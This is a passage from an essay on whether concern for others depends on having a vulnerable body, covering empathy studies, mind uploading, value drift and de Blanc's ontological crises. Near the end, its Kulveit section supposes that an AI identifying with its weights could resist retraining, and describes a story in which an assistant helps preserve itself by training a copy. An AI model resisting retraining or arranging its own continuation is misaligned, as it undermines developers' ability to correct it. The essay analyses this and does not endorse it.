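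Coupling has its own weakness, which is that an agent might relieve its distress without helping its partner. A warden who can't bear the sound of the flood siren might run to the lower town, or she might switch the siren off. The possessors couldn't switch off their distress directly, so they could relieve it only by feeding the partner. A more capable agent might find an easier way. A coupled possessor would also presumably feed a crate wired to send the same distress signal, even though the crate doesn't need food.

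### People who have never felt pain

Some people are born unable to feel pain. If people had to have felt pain to be concerned about someone else's, those born without it should be largely indifferent to others in pain. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared patients with this rare condition to people who felt pain normally. The patients rated verbal descriptions of painful situations much as the others did, and were about as likely to see pain in a person's face.

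When the patients watched videos of injuries in which nobody winced or cried out, they rated the pain lower on average than the comparison group did, their ratings varied more, and they found the videos less upsetting. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, but empathy made no such difference in the comparison group. The researchers concluded that a person can empathize with pain without ever having felt it, but may greatly underestimate it, especially when there are few emotional cues.

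Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron followed this up in 2009 with brain scans. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy among doctors, reports that in patients and controls alike, seeing others in pain activated the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which also respond when a person feels pain. But according to the British Psychological Society, the controls seemed to simulate the pain in a more bodily way. The more empathic a patient was, the more the videos activated areas involved in taking another person's perspective, which suggests that the patients used their imagination to make up for what they couldn't feel.

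Cognition and Culture's *Is resonance the cement of society?* presents the 2009 study as a challenge to the theory that sympathy and morality depend on automatically echoing other people's feelings. The pain researcher Marco Loggia, quoted in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, gives a more ordinary example of the puzzle: people feel for a dog that has hurt its tail, though they have never had a tail.

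The brain scans allow other interpretations. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, a 2017 study, suggests that the two regions may respond to anything important rather than to pain in particular, or that the patients' brains may have developed differently because they never felt pain. In its own experiment, hypnosis that reduced people's pain also weakened their brains' response to the pain of others. A 2021 experiment with 45 volunteers, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, used a fake painkilling gel to reduce pain in the right hand only. The volunteers' empathy for injuries to other people's right hands didn't fall, and neither did the related brain activity. So feeling less pain may sometimes reduce a person's response to pain in others, but reducing pain in one part of the body doesn't seem to reduce the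 response to other people's pain in that same part.

*Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* (2024) also discusses people born without a limb. They too feel distress at pictures of injuries, including injuries to the limb they lack, apparently because they can think about what the other person is going through.

All of these people have vulnerable bodies. Someone who can't feel pain is in more danger than most, because they may not notice a burn or a broken bone. The people studied can also feel fear and grief, and they grew up depending on others. The studies are therefore evidence against the idea that concern about a harm requires having felt it, but they can't show whether an agent that had never had anything to lose would be concerned for others.

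They do make the weak claim more specific. A mind without pain might care about people and still misjudge how badly something hurts them, particularly when they can't show it, like the man asleep in the channel.

### Spinal injury and psychopathy

A spinal cord injury can block many of the signals between body and brain. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who was himself paralysed, published interviews with 25 men about their feelings before and after such injuries. Many said their fear and anger had weakened, especially those with injuries high on the cord, which disconnect more of the body. But many also said they had become more sentimental and cried more easily. Later researchers have often found much less weakening, or none. Even Hohmann's results don't suggest that losing these signals makes people cold, since the feelings that faded most were those that prepare someone to fight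 or run away.

In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025) studied empathy directly by comparing 15 people who had complete injuries in the chest region of the spinal cord with 15 uninjured people. The injured group averaged 16.7 on the part of a questionnaire that measures sympathy and compassion, compared with 20.4 for the uninjured group. The injured group also scored lower on taking other people's points of view. They took longer to classify pictures of a needle touching someone's hand as painful, averaging about 0.94 seconds compared with 0.79, but classified pictures of a cotton bud just as fast.

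Chronic pain could explain this difference better than lost sensation does, which weakens it as evidence that a person needs bodily feeling in order to care. All 15 injured people had chronic pain, and those who had found it most unpleasant over the previous eight months reported the least concern for others. Galli and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Guadagni and colleagues of people with injuries higher up the spine, in the neck. On the same questionnaire, the only clear difference between these people and uninjured people was that the injured group was better at taking another's point of view. Their injuries were incomplete, however, so some signals from the body may still have reached the brain.

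Galli and colleagues suggest that long-lasting pain can make people more self-centred, perhaps because they come to treat another person's pain as one more threat. Their 2025 study provides limited evidence, since it had only 30 participants and relied heavily on self-reports. But if their interpretation is right, it counts against the expectation that suffering would make an agent kinder. A robot constantly worried about its battery, for example, might have little attention left for anyone else.

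Spinal injuries also leave much of the body's communication with the brain intact. The vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut, doesn't run through the spinal cord, and hormones travel in the blood. Someone who thinks caring depends on bodily regulation can reasonably say that people with these injuries still have plenty of bodily regulation.

People with psychopathy get hungry, grow old and die like everyone else, but they show little remorse or sympathy. Many understand other people well enough to manipulate them, just as an uncoupled possessor could see exactly how hungry its partner was. A vulnerable body is therefore not enough to make even a human care about others. A defender of the bodily view could partly answer this by pointing out that psychologists have long associated psychopathy with unusually weak fear. Perhaps these people have as much to lose as anyone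 but feel it less. The explanation would then be how the brain responds to the body's vulnerability, rather than the vulnerability itself.

### Circuits that reward concern

According to a rival explanation, people care about one another because evolution gave them particular brain circuits for it, and vulnerable creatures without those circuits don't. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, developed this account in detail. He thinks much of the human brain learns almost from scratch during a lifetime, while older parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply the innate rewards that steer what it learns. Some of those rewards are social, and in his 2025 posts he distinguishes a reward for other people's happiness, which becomes a penalty when someone we care about suffers, from a reward for winning other people's approval.

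This explanation fits the human evidence fairly well. People who can't feel pain and people with spinal injuries could still have the social circuits, whereas in psychopathy the circuits might work differently. *Walking a fine line* also cites studies of brain damage as evidence that sharing a feeling and understanding it depend on different brain regions. But researchers can easily make the explanation fit each case afterwards by proposing a suitable circuit. It would be stronger if they could identify the circuit independently and show that changing it alone changes a person's concern. Sanyal could do this to the simulated controller by cutting only the coupling.

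Sarma and Hay rely on a similar idea when they trace the mammalian part of human values to Panksepp and Biven's seven emotional systems. The care system, which they associate with the hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin, produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones. The panic or grief system makes separation from them painful, which leads animals to seek company again. The other five are seeking, rage, fear, lust and play. Panksepp and Biven locate these systems mostly below the cortex, in what they call "a few ounces of brain tissue".

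On this view, metabolism explains why the circuits evolved, but it doesn't drive them from moment to moment. A tiger has much the same metabolic needs as a flood warden. It also has a care system, which it uses for its cubs, but only the warden's extends to the man in the channel.

Sarma and Hay don't think a machine needs stakes of its own. They build on three principles from Stuart Russell, one of which is that a machine should have no purpose except to realise human values, and no innate desire to protect itself. They also distinguish anthropomorphic bias, the mistake of assuming any AI will resemble a person, from anthropomorphic design, which means deliberately building one that does in some respects. In their thought experiment, an AI starts with a core of mammalian goals and studies all of humanity's digitised books, films and online news. They expect its values to become gradually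 more human as it studies them.

Their proposal is unclear about whether an agent would start with the belief that humans are mammals that grieve, or with something that plays the role of grief in the agent itself. The belief would help it predict people, learn faster and make fewer dangerous mistakes, but a fraudster could use the same belief. If Russell's principle has already made the agent want what people want, the belief may be all it needs. Otherwise, it would need the circuit or something that does the same job.

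### What a designed learner would need

If the circuit explanation is right, a designer who wants a machine to care about people should concentrate on what its reward depends on, and wouldn't have to make it hungry or mortal. A battery that runs down wouldn't improve Sarma and Hay's robot, which cooks the family's cat. The robot would need some equivalent of the care system that covered the family, and enough knowledge of mammals to see that losing the cat would hurt the family.

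A body might still help an artificial agent understand people. Yoshida and Man's decoder works because both agents express hunger in the same way, so each can interpret the other from its own experience. A robot whose worst experience is a low battery can't interpret bereavement this way. It would have to learn about grief from what people say and do, as people who can't feel pain learn about pain. Those people seem to understand others' pain well when they have words and faces to go on, so a machine that learned from plenty of both might too, but it would probably need extra help with harms that people suffer silently.

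Copying the human circuits exactly would also copy rage, which Panksepp and Biven list along with care. Human concern is also selective, and Galli and colleagues mention repeated findings that people are less willing to help those outside their own group. In the terms of the food-sharing game, people's *w* varies by partner and may be close to zero for strangers. A designer could choose more equal weights than evolution did, provided the machine could tell who counts as a partner.

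A designer who gives a machine both needs and concern for others has to balance them. In the one-step food-sharing game, the possessor shares only if the weight *w* is greater than its own chance of running low. With a weight of 0.5, it shares when that chance is 10 per cent, but at 60 per cent it eats the food and leaves its partner hungry. The more vulnerable Man and Damasio make their robot, the stronger its empathy will have to be.

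## Whether an uploaded human would keep caring about humans

A robot's designer has to decide how much other people's hunger should matter to it, but nobody has to decide this for an upload. If the scan is good enough, it copies a flood warden's care for her neighbours along with everything else about her, including her temper and her partiality for her own street. People disagree about whether that care would last.

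### An exact copy with the same inputs

Those who expect it to last usually start from functional organisation. Think of a brain as something that receives an input, acts, and moves into a new state. Two rules then describe it:

next state = F(state, input)

action = G(state, input)

Suppose the upload has the warden's F and G, wakes in the state she was in during the scan, and then receives exactly the inputs she would have received. It takes the action she would have taken and moves into the state she would have moved into, so its second action matches hers too, as does every later action for as long as the inputs match. This is true whatever F and G run on. Real brains are noisy, so a real copy would have the same probability of taking each action as she would, but might not take the same one. She might also decide differently herself if she could live the same evening twice.

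This is close to a tautology, but anyone who thinks the upload would stop caring about humans still has to explain whether the copy has the wrong rules, starts in the wrong state, receives different inputs, or has its rules altered later. Saying that the upload is only software doesn't answer that question.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls such a copy a functional isomorph of the brain. Each neuron has a matching computational element that gives the same output for the same input, and the copy also includes whatever other parts of the brain matter. He gives it artificial eyes, ears and limbs, in either the ordinary world or a virtual one, so his upload has a body of some kind. He openly assumes that such a copy is possible, but no program could reproduce the brain exactly if some part of it did something that no computer could calculate.

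### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers asks whether this copy would be conscious. He imagines tiny devices that each attach to one neuron, learn to do what it does, and then take its place. Over hours or months they replace the whole brain. Consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade out, or stay.

If consciousness vanished when one part was replaced, we could divide that part into smaller pieces and replace those one at a time. Eventually a single neuron, or a piece of one, would have to make the difference between full consciousness and none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If consciousness faded gradually, the warden might at some stage see only in black and white, for example, but still describe the warning lights as orange and believe she saw that color. Chalmers doubts that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience. The remaining possibility is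 that consciousness persists throughout the replacement, in which case the finished upload is conscious too.

Chalmers assumes from the outset that an upload would behave like the original, so his argument can't be cited as proof of it. Each device does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, so the warden says and does what she would have anyway. He needs this assumption to make fading consciousness look strange. Someone who doubts that her concern would survive can doubt that anyone could build such devices.

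The argument is more useful against someone who thinks that concern requires feeling, and who could accept that the upload would close the gates but deny that it cared about anyone. If Chalmers is right, the upload would also feel what the warden felt. He calls consciousness an *organisational invariant*, meaning a property that depends only on a system's pattern of causes. Being a computer is another such property, because a simulated computer really computes, but being wet is not, because simulated rain doesn't make anything wet.

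Gradual replacement also leaves most of the warden's body intact. Her heart, lungs and stomach keep sending signals while the devices replace her neurons, so we can infer little from the story about an upload that loses all those signals at once.

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2012) distrusts this style of reasoning. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, he discusses a similar story by the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a man called Jack, who gets cochlear implants, then memory implants, and finally an artificial brain. Kurzweil argues that Jack is still Jack after each step and must therefore still be Jack at the end. Hauskeller replies that water cooled one degree at a time stays liquid for many steps and then freezes. Jack's self might likewise survive many replacements and disappear at the last one.

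Anyone can tell ice from water, but Hauskeller thinks a different self with all of Jack's properties could replace Jack's self without anyone noticing. That new self would presumably love the people Jack loved. So even if Hauskeller is right that uploading kills the warden, the lower town would be no less safe.

Hauskeller's doubts about separating the mind from the body are more of a threat. He argues that people love, laugh and feel empathy, whereas a brain does none of these things and is only one of the organs they use. Damage to the brain damages the mind, but he argues that this doesn't show that the brain produces the mind, since painting a window black stops us seeing through it and we don't conclude that windows produce sight. Every self we have met has lived in a body and dealt with other people through it. He therefore expects even a successful upload to be a "stripped-down, rudimentary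 self", and wonders whether we could care even for ourselves in that form.

If the brain is like a window, copying it alone would give the upload the wrong rules, and the upload might be indifferent to people from the start. Hauskeller accepts that only experiment can show whether an emulated brain would have a mind at all. His remark about the selves we have met has the same limit as the clinical studies of pain and paralysis, because it too draws only on people with bodies. The remark is also mainly a reason against emulating only the brain, and someone who took it seriously could try to emulate the rest of the body as well.

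### Hunger, thirst and fatigue

In *Welcome to Less Wrong 5th thread March 2013* (2013), a discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, one participant claimed that uploads have lost their humanity by definition. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that if he became an upload, he would still want roughly what he wants now, provided the emulation was faithful. He added that someone who was altruistic towards humanity would probably remain so.

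His opponent asked what the emulation would include. He expected that in most cases it would have no body and so would never be hungry, thirsty or tired, which he thought made it a new type of agent. He cited the psychologist Abraham Maslow's pyramid of human needs, which has food and sleep at the bottom. He argued that a being without those needs, or one that could satisfy them all with unlimited simulated supplies, would not want what humans want. Once free of human weaknesses, it might also lose its loyalty to a group it no longer belonged to.

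Someone else gave the example of a college student who has never had to worry about food or shelter, but whom everyone still considers psychologically human. The opponent replied that he spent most of his own day sleeping, eating, drinking, having sex and exercising, and that he worked to meet his family's bodily needs. The other participant answered that people who can't eat normally for medical reasons are no less human, and that paying for computer time instead of rent would hardly change how he thought.

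The student gets hungry before lunch but doesn't fear starving, so the two men were partly arguing about different things. An upload with a simulated body and plenty of simulated food would be in the student's position. An upload with no body would not feel hunger, and no human example is close to that case.

Another participant pointed out that if certain experiences make people want what they want, designers could give uploads those experiences. The opponent objected that simulated wood isn't wood, even if it burns in the simulation. This is the same contrast as in Chalmers's rainstorm example, and it weakens the proposal less than it seems to. A simulated log can't warm a real room, but an upload connected to the sluice can close the real gates, and if it closes them so that nobody drowns, the neighbours have most of what they wanted from the warden.

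The opponent then conceded the main point, that an exact simulation of a human, with all the usual human limitations, would probably want what real humans want. He still objected that copying everyone into a computer and then killing them would destroy humanity, and that losing any part of humanity is unacceptable. A person can accept that objection and still expect the copies to be altruistic.

Wei Dai's side also made concessions. Dai himself predicts only that a faithful emulation would have "roughly" the same wants. One of his defenders accepted that a lot depends on what an upload leaves out. Another said that an altruistic upload would certainly still be altruistic one minute after waking, and that new surroundings would change it only if the same experiences would have changed the original person. This defender treated modifying the upload's code as a separate case.

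### Quadriplegics, cocaine and cannibals

Byrnes had a similar argument in the comments under *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, where somebody claimed that love, caring and family belong to the biological body. Byrnes asked about people who have been quadriplegic all their lives, who love other people although they can't use their limbs. If an ideal emulation replaced such a person's brain, with similar but digital input and output channels, Byrnes expected that it would still love other people.

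His opponent answered that a person who could easily die has good reason to express love, because it moves others to look after them. The emulation would need less looking after, so it would immediately have other concerns, such as getting a different body. He added that a person on a steady drip of cocaine, or permanently drunk, would soon have different values even though only the brain's inputs had changed. The same person would also have different values living among cannibals than among Shakers, a celibate Christian sect.

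The drugs are a bad example because cocaine changes the rules the brain follows, by altering how neurons signal to one another, rather than acting as an input like a sight or a piece of news. Byrnes was baffled to see it used as evidence that the mind doesn't come from the brain. He compared this to arguing that torque doesn't come from a car's engine because the engine produces less of it when thrown into the ocean. His opponent accepted the comparison and said that this was his point, since a mind also depends on its entire environment.

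The cannibal example is better, but it applies equally to people with ordinary brains. If the warden went to live among cannibals, she might come to accept cannibalism, and so might her upload. This is a reason to watch where an upload lives and whom it talks to, but not to expect it to change more than she would.

Love's usefulness to the frail may explain where love came from, but, as with metabolism, it doesn't show what love depends on now. Children often go on loving their parents after they stop depending on them for food, and the opponent gave no evidence that an upload would be different.

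He allowed that a digital copy might have human values if someone replicated all the biological conditions. Byrnes had specified similar input and output channels, and he was very confident that people could also make digital minds with nothing like human values. Both now accepted that a digital mind could love, but they disagreed about how much of the body and its surroundings would have to be replicated. Quadriplegia can't settle that, because a quadriplegic person still has hormones, a gut and a beating heart.

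### What could change an upload after it wakes

If an upload stopped caring about people because it lacked bodily signals, a simulated body could supply those signals. A program could lower the upload's simulated blood sugar before dinner and make its simulated heart race at the sound of a siren. The lack of bodily signals is the only thing that might change an upload as a result of having no body.

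New surroundings are an obvious example. Chalmers imagines uploading a man called Dave without destroying his brain, which leaves both a BioDave and a DigiDave. He thinks it natural to say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends. The warden's upload might therefore wake up still loving her husband of thirty years, while he goes home with the original warden. That could make the upload bitter, and simulating bodily functions such as digestion wouldn't prevent it. A human in the same position could become bitter for the same reasons. Hauskeller thinks people would find it hard to love a software program even if it were conscious, so the town may treat the upload more coldly than it treated the warden.

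Uploading could also change a person's surroundings by giving them more power. Human decency developed mostly among rough equals who could retaliate or leave. An upload that ran faster than everyone else, had many copies and controlled what others could access would be in a position that humans have often handled badly, so it could start behaving worse even if nobody altered its mind.

An upload could also edit itself, and it might edit its bodily signals first. Suppose the warden's upload has a faithful simulated body and can't sleep after a drowning. It turns down the insomnia, which seems sensible. Having slept well, it sees less point in the dread it feels whenever the river rises, so it turns that down too. *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a similar slide, in which a person modifies their brain a little, finds that permanent bliss no longer seems so bad, and modifies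 it a little more. They envy people who are never unhappy, and they could become like them at any time.

An agent's reasons for protecting its goals offer little help here, because each edit looks harmless when the upload makes it. One participant in the 2013 thread said that after waking as an upload, he would first try to preserve his values. He expected a race against time, because his code would still be the tangle evolution produced and he would have to find his altruism in it before he could protect it.

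Some people who are relaxed about uploading still worry about higher intelligence. One wrote that he prefers people not to suffer, however boring they are, and couldn't see why a change of substrate would alter that. But he expected that doubling his intelligence overnight would radically change his values within hours, and that multiplying it by ten would give him values he couldn't now comprehend. The person arguing with him predicted that such a mind would not care about humans at all. He compared its situation to being stuck forever at a party with people so dull that he could predict every word, and added that he neither loved nor hated individual insects.

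Someone can find people boring and still care whether they drown. Many adults find babies dull company but would wade into a river to save one. One reply was that adults care about babies because evolution gave them a strong drive to do so, and that an enhanced mind might lack any such drive towards ordinary humans. On Byrnes's account of the brain, however, an upload would have the circuits behind that drive, and would keep them unless the enhancement damaged them. The comparison with insects is also incomplete, because no human remembers having been an insect, whereas an enhanced upload might remember being the warden, or at least be able to look up that past.

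The same sceptic argued that since a mind could value any of a nearly infinite number of things, the chance that it would value humans must be tiny. This would follow if enhancement replaced a mind's values at random. But an upload starts with human values, so the chance depends on how much enhancement changes them. His opponent made roughly this point, but said he had no idea how large the change would be. An enhanced mind might value humans above everything, or crystal lattices, or might switch itself off. He thought some improvements, such as a larger short-term memory, might leave a person's values unchanged, but he didn't believe his own values could be fully separated from his intelligence.

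Speed is the least discussed of these changes, and it could matter even if nobody changed anything else about the upload. At a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute telephone call would last about a week for the upload. If it takes five minutes to wake the man in the channel, the upload waits about three and a half days. It would need great patience to keep treating him as company, although it might still think it wrong to drown him. It could slow down whenever it dealt with people, but a rival that didn't would get more done.

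### The first minute and the thousandth year

In a 2013 discussion, one participant guaranteed that an uploaded human would be altruistic for the first minute. Someone replied that there would also be a 999,999th minute, almost two years later. The guarantee follows from the upload being an exact copy, but it doesn't cover how much the upload's values would change over a long life, which nobody has measured.

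Suppose 99.9 per cent of a value survives each *subjective* year, meaning each year as the upload experiences it. The share left after *t* such years is 0.999^t.

| Subjective time | Share of the value left | Calendar time at a thousandfold speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.9% | about 9 hours |
| 50 years | about 95% | about 18 days |
| 1,000 years | about 37% | 1 year |

The rate is invented only to show how much the length of time matters. Over a working life, the loss would be too small for most colleagues to notice. But if the warden's neighbours went away for a year, an upload running a thousand times faster would lose nearly two-thirds of its concern for them before they returned.

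Losing that much concern would not necessarily change what the upload did. If on waking it would idle the turbines for up to 1,000 hours to save one stranger, after 1,000 subjective years it would do so for only about 368 hours. It would still send someone to wake the man in the channel, because that takes a few minutes. If saving a stranger meant idling the turbines for 500 hours, the upload would do it at first but stop after about 693 subjective years. People who tested it only with easy cases would see no change.

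Drift need not compound like this, either. If half of the value depended on something that never eroded, 68 per cent would be left after 1,000 years instead of 37. Small changes might cancel out, as when one bad winter makes a person less sympathetic and the next makes them more so. The loss could also speed up, because an upload that cared less about people would make less effort to keep caring about them. Unlike a person, an upload could check for drift by storing a copy of its younger self and running it every few decades to ask what it thought of the current version.

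This drift in values doesn't depend on what the upload is made of. A human who lived for 1,000 years might drift just as far, but human lives are too short for us to find out. Values change from one generation to the next partly because the people who held the old ones die. An upload could go through 1,000 years of experience in a single mind within a year.

### Which uploads people would copy

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed forecast of a society of uploads, which he calls ems. He assumes that people will learn to copy brains well before they understand them well enough to redesign them. People could therefore make only modest adjustments to early uploads, which would remain recognisably human. They would remember human lives and have human friendships, loves and rivalries. Most would live and work in virtual bodies that need never go hungry or fall ill.

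He expects large changes anyway, because employers would copy some people far more than others. He forecasts that most uploads would descend from perhaps a few hundred unusually productive humans. A typical upload might run about a thousand times faster than a person, and the era might last only one or two calendar years.

Copying on this scale could turn a rare type into the majority. A company might scan 1,000 flood wardens, of whom 990 care about strangers and 10 don't. If it made 10 copies of each caring warden and 10,000 of each indifferent one, 100,000 of the 109,900 copies, or 91 per cent, would be indifferent. But the company might easily find that caring wardens did the job better, and copying them more would enlarge their majority. Hanson gives reasons to expect selection for productive workers, but how those workers would feel about the people outside is an open question.

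His forecast also makes the 1,000-year upload less likely. He thinks minds become less flexible as they gain experience, so old uploads would retire and employers would replace them with fresh copies of younger ones. A copy made from a stored scan starts again with whatever concern for humans the scan recorded, though employers would still choose which scans to keep. Most working uploads might therefore have drifted for only a few decades, even at the end of an era lasting 1,000 subjective years.

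### What anyone has emulated so far

Nobody is close to testing any of this on a person. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but simulations still reproduce only part of what the worm does. In April 2025 a group of laboratories published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with around 200,000 cells and half a billion connections.

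The fruit fly is the most advanced case of brain emulation. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fly's entire brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a working model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the neurons that make a fly extend its proboscis to feed. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions.

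In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a brain model of this kind to a simulated body and released a video of the simulated fly walking, grooming and feeding. This is probably the closest anyone has come to uploading an animal with a body, but it is far from Chalmers's functional isomorph. The brain model mostly selected what to do, while separate controllers moved the legs. Its wiring came from one fly, but it has none of that fly's memories and can't learn.

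A wiring map also leaves out much of the brain's chemistry. This could matter for human uploads, because Panksepp and Biven associate the care system with oxytocin. A scan that recorded every connection but got the hormones wrong might produce an upload that talked like the original but felt nothing for the people the original cared about. The care would be missing from the start, without any drift in the upload's values. Shiu's model of the fly brain has a similar gap on a smaller scale. A living fly responds more strongly to sugar when it is starving, partly because of chemical signals that the map doesn't record, but the model responds the same way regardless of hunger.

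## What happens to human values when death, harm and self change their meaning

If a scan captured everything about the warden, hormones included, her upload would want not to die as strongly as she did before the scan. But if the water authority asked to pause her until spring to save electricity, she couldn't answer from her wish not to die alone, because she formed it in a life where nobody could stop for months and then resume. Words such as "die", "hurt" and "me" fitted a being with one body and one life. Where they no longer fit, an agent has to reinterpret its values before it can act on them, even if those values are intact.

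### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this kind of difficulty an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's model of its environment, including the states it can be in. A programmer who scores those states by hand must use a model she understands. If the agent later adopts a better model, its goal may refer to things that the new model leaves out. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics tries to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and no longer knows how to score any state.

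A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because the designer cares about the world, and inputs are only a stand-in for it that the agent might manipulate.

His own solution is to translate the goal. Let U score the states of the old model. He looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, and scores each new state by the old states it corresponds to. The correspondence can be uncertain, so

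U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) U(r)

where s is a state in the new model, the sum runs over the old states r, and φ(r | s) is the probability that s corresponds to r.

To find φ, de Blanc assumes that both models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with some probability, and the agent observes something. Suppose we translate a new state into the old model, use that model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back with a second map. If the maps are good, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent will observe. De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when a prediction gives a low probability to something that is likely to happen, and chooses the pair of maps with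 the smallest total divergence. The method doesn't use the states' names, so an agent can't match states just because both models call one "alive".

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The program started with random maps between the old squares and the new ones and improved them step by step, and different runs produced different maps. In the best of ten runs, each new end matched the corresponding old end, and the new middle square matched the two old middle squares about equally. The agent therefore still heads for the right-hand end. If it had valued the four squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same map would give the five squares values of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

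De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, which excludes a move from a body to a computer. And he expects the two models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality. But the warden was right about her old life, in which people who stopped for a whole winter didn't start again. Her upload needs a new model because her circumstances have changed, so we have less reason to expect the old states to correspond to the new ones.

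### Four states and two ways to stay alive

Suppose the upload assigns a score of 1 to being alive and 0 to being dead. She can now be running, paused, deleted with a backup in storage, or copied, with a second version of her elsewhere.

One reasonable translation, the continuity map, assumes that survival depends on whether her present stream of thought continues. Running counts as alive, and so does being copied, because the original continues. Deletion counts as dead, even if someone later starts a copy from the backup. A pause gets a 0.5 probability of being alive, because nothing is happening, as in a corpse, but everything she needs for her next thought is still in place, as in a sleeper.

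The recovery map is based instead on the assumption that death was bad because nobody came back from it. So she counts as alive in any state from which somebody could restart her, including all four.

One night the river threatens to flood the hall that houses her computer, and the operators offer her some choices. Each value below is the probability that she isn't lost multiplied by the probability that the resulting state counts as alive.

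| Option | Chance of losing every version | Continuity map | Recovery map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running in the hall | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pause, in a sealed case | 5% | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| Delete, with a backup in another town | 1% | 0 | 0.99 |
| Keep running, with a copy in another town | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.999 |

The copy doesn't help her on the continuity map, because the original still has a 10 per cent chance of being lost. Copying is still at least as good as any other option on both maps. But if the authority forbids two versions of one employee, then on the continuity map she should keep running through the flood, and deletion is certain death. On the recovery map the order of the three remaining options is exactly reversed, so deletion is the safest choice.

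There is a case for each map. Nagel (1970) points out in *Death* that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and spending twenty years in a coma before dying without waking. Yet people are attracted to suspended animation if conscious life resumes afterwards. The value of a pause therefore seems to depend on how it ends, which favours the recovery map. It also means that an agent needs to know more than that it is "paused"; it needs to know whether it will resume. But Nagel's sleeper stays in one body, whereas an operator could start a backup while the original was still running. That wouldn't move the upload into the second computer, and it is hard to see why deleting her before starting the backup would do so.

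De Blanc's criterion wouldn't clearly settle the matter either. In the old model, a dead agent can never act again. A deleted agent with a backup can't act while it is deleted, but it can be restored. Which old state deletion matches better would depend on how quickly the operators usually restore what they delete, and that may have little to do with why the warden minded dying.

His method does rule out valuing any number of copies at more than 1, because a weighted average of old scores can't exceed the highest old score. An upload who thought four hundred copies of her were four hundred times as good as one would have acquired a new value.

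People often deal with unforeseen cases by asking what a wish or rule was for. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, borrows an example from Wittgenstein. Someone told to show the children a game teaches them to gamble with dice. The person who asked can truthfully say that he didn't mean that sort of game, although he hadn't thought about dice when he asked. Similarly, the warden might realise that she wanted to live mainly so that somebody would look after her daughter, which a restored backup could do. Asking what a wish was for works well when the wish serves a further purpose. If she values her continued existence for its own sake, she has no further purpose to consult and may just have to decide what she meant.

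### Which self an AI system would preserve

The upload at least begins with a clear idea of who she is. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that AI systems lack even that. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah, all growing from one root system. Each tree can be felled while the others stay standing, so in one sense it is an individual, but in another sense the whole grove is a single organism. Kulveit thinks a language model's individuality is at least as strange, and lists several things that "it" could refer to when people talk about a model.

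| What counts as the self | What would preserve it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Keeping the exchange going, or saving it so that it can resume | The user deleting it |
| One model, meaning a particular set of trained weights | Keeping the weights as they are, or copying them elsewhere | Deletion or heavy retraining |
| A model family, meaning successive versions with one name and a similar character | Passing that character on to the next version | The developer abandoning the character |

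When the water authority retrains its language model each spring, it ends the self that consists of the model's weights. If the self is the model family, the retraining may be ordinary growth, and it makes no difference to a conversation that finished in January. A system that identified with its weights would have a reason to resist the retraining, while one that identified with the model family might help with it.

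A character could also survive without its original weights, since a developer with enough recorded conversations could probably train another model to play it. Kulveit asked ChatGPT 4.5 to write a story along these lines, in which a user is afraid of losing an assistant when the company updates or replaces it. The assistant suggests that the user save their conversations, generate many more by having it answer questions about itself, and train a freely available model on the result. The story shows that a model can describe such a plan, but it doesn't show that a model would carry one out.

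Kulveit advises checking whether a conclusion about AI still holds if we change what counts as the individual, or if there turns out to be no stable individual. For example, some safety schemes set one AI system to oppose another. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the two fence. A real fight is hard to produce because one brain is planning both sides, and two systems with the same training might be similarly poor opponents. Anyone who measures whether a trained model tries to preserve itself also has to ask what the model was trying to preserve.

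Humans avoid most of these puzzles because our bodies don't change so fast and so irregularly that we can't recognise one another. Hart observes that our moral and legal life depends on this fact, which we rarely notice. A promise only works if the person who made it can still be identified when it falls due. If the upload promises on Monday to watch the gates on Saturday, and the authority has made four hundred copies of her by Friday, it isn't obvious who owes Saturday's work.

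### Rules for creatures who can hurt each other

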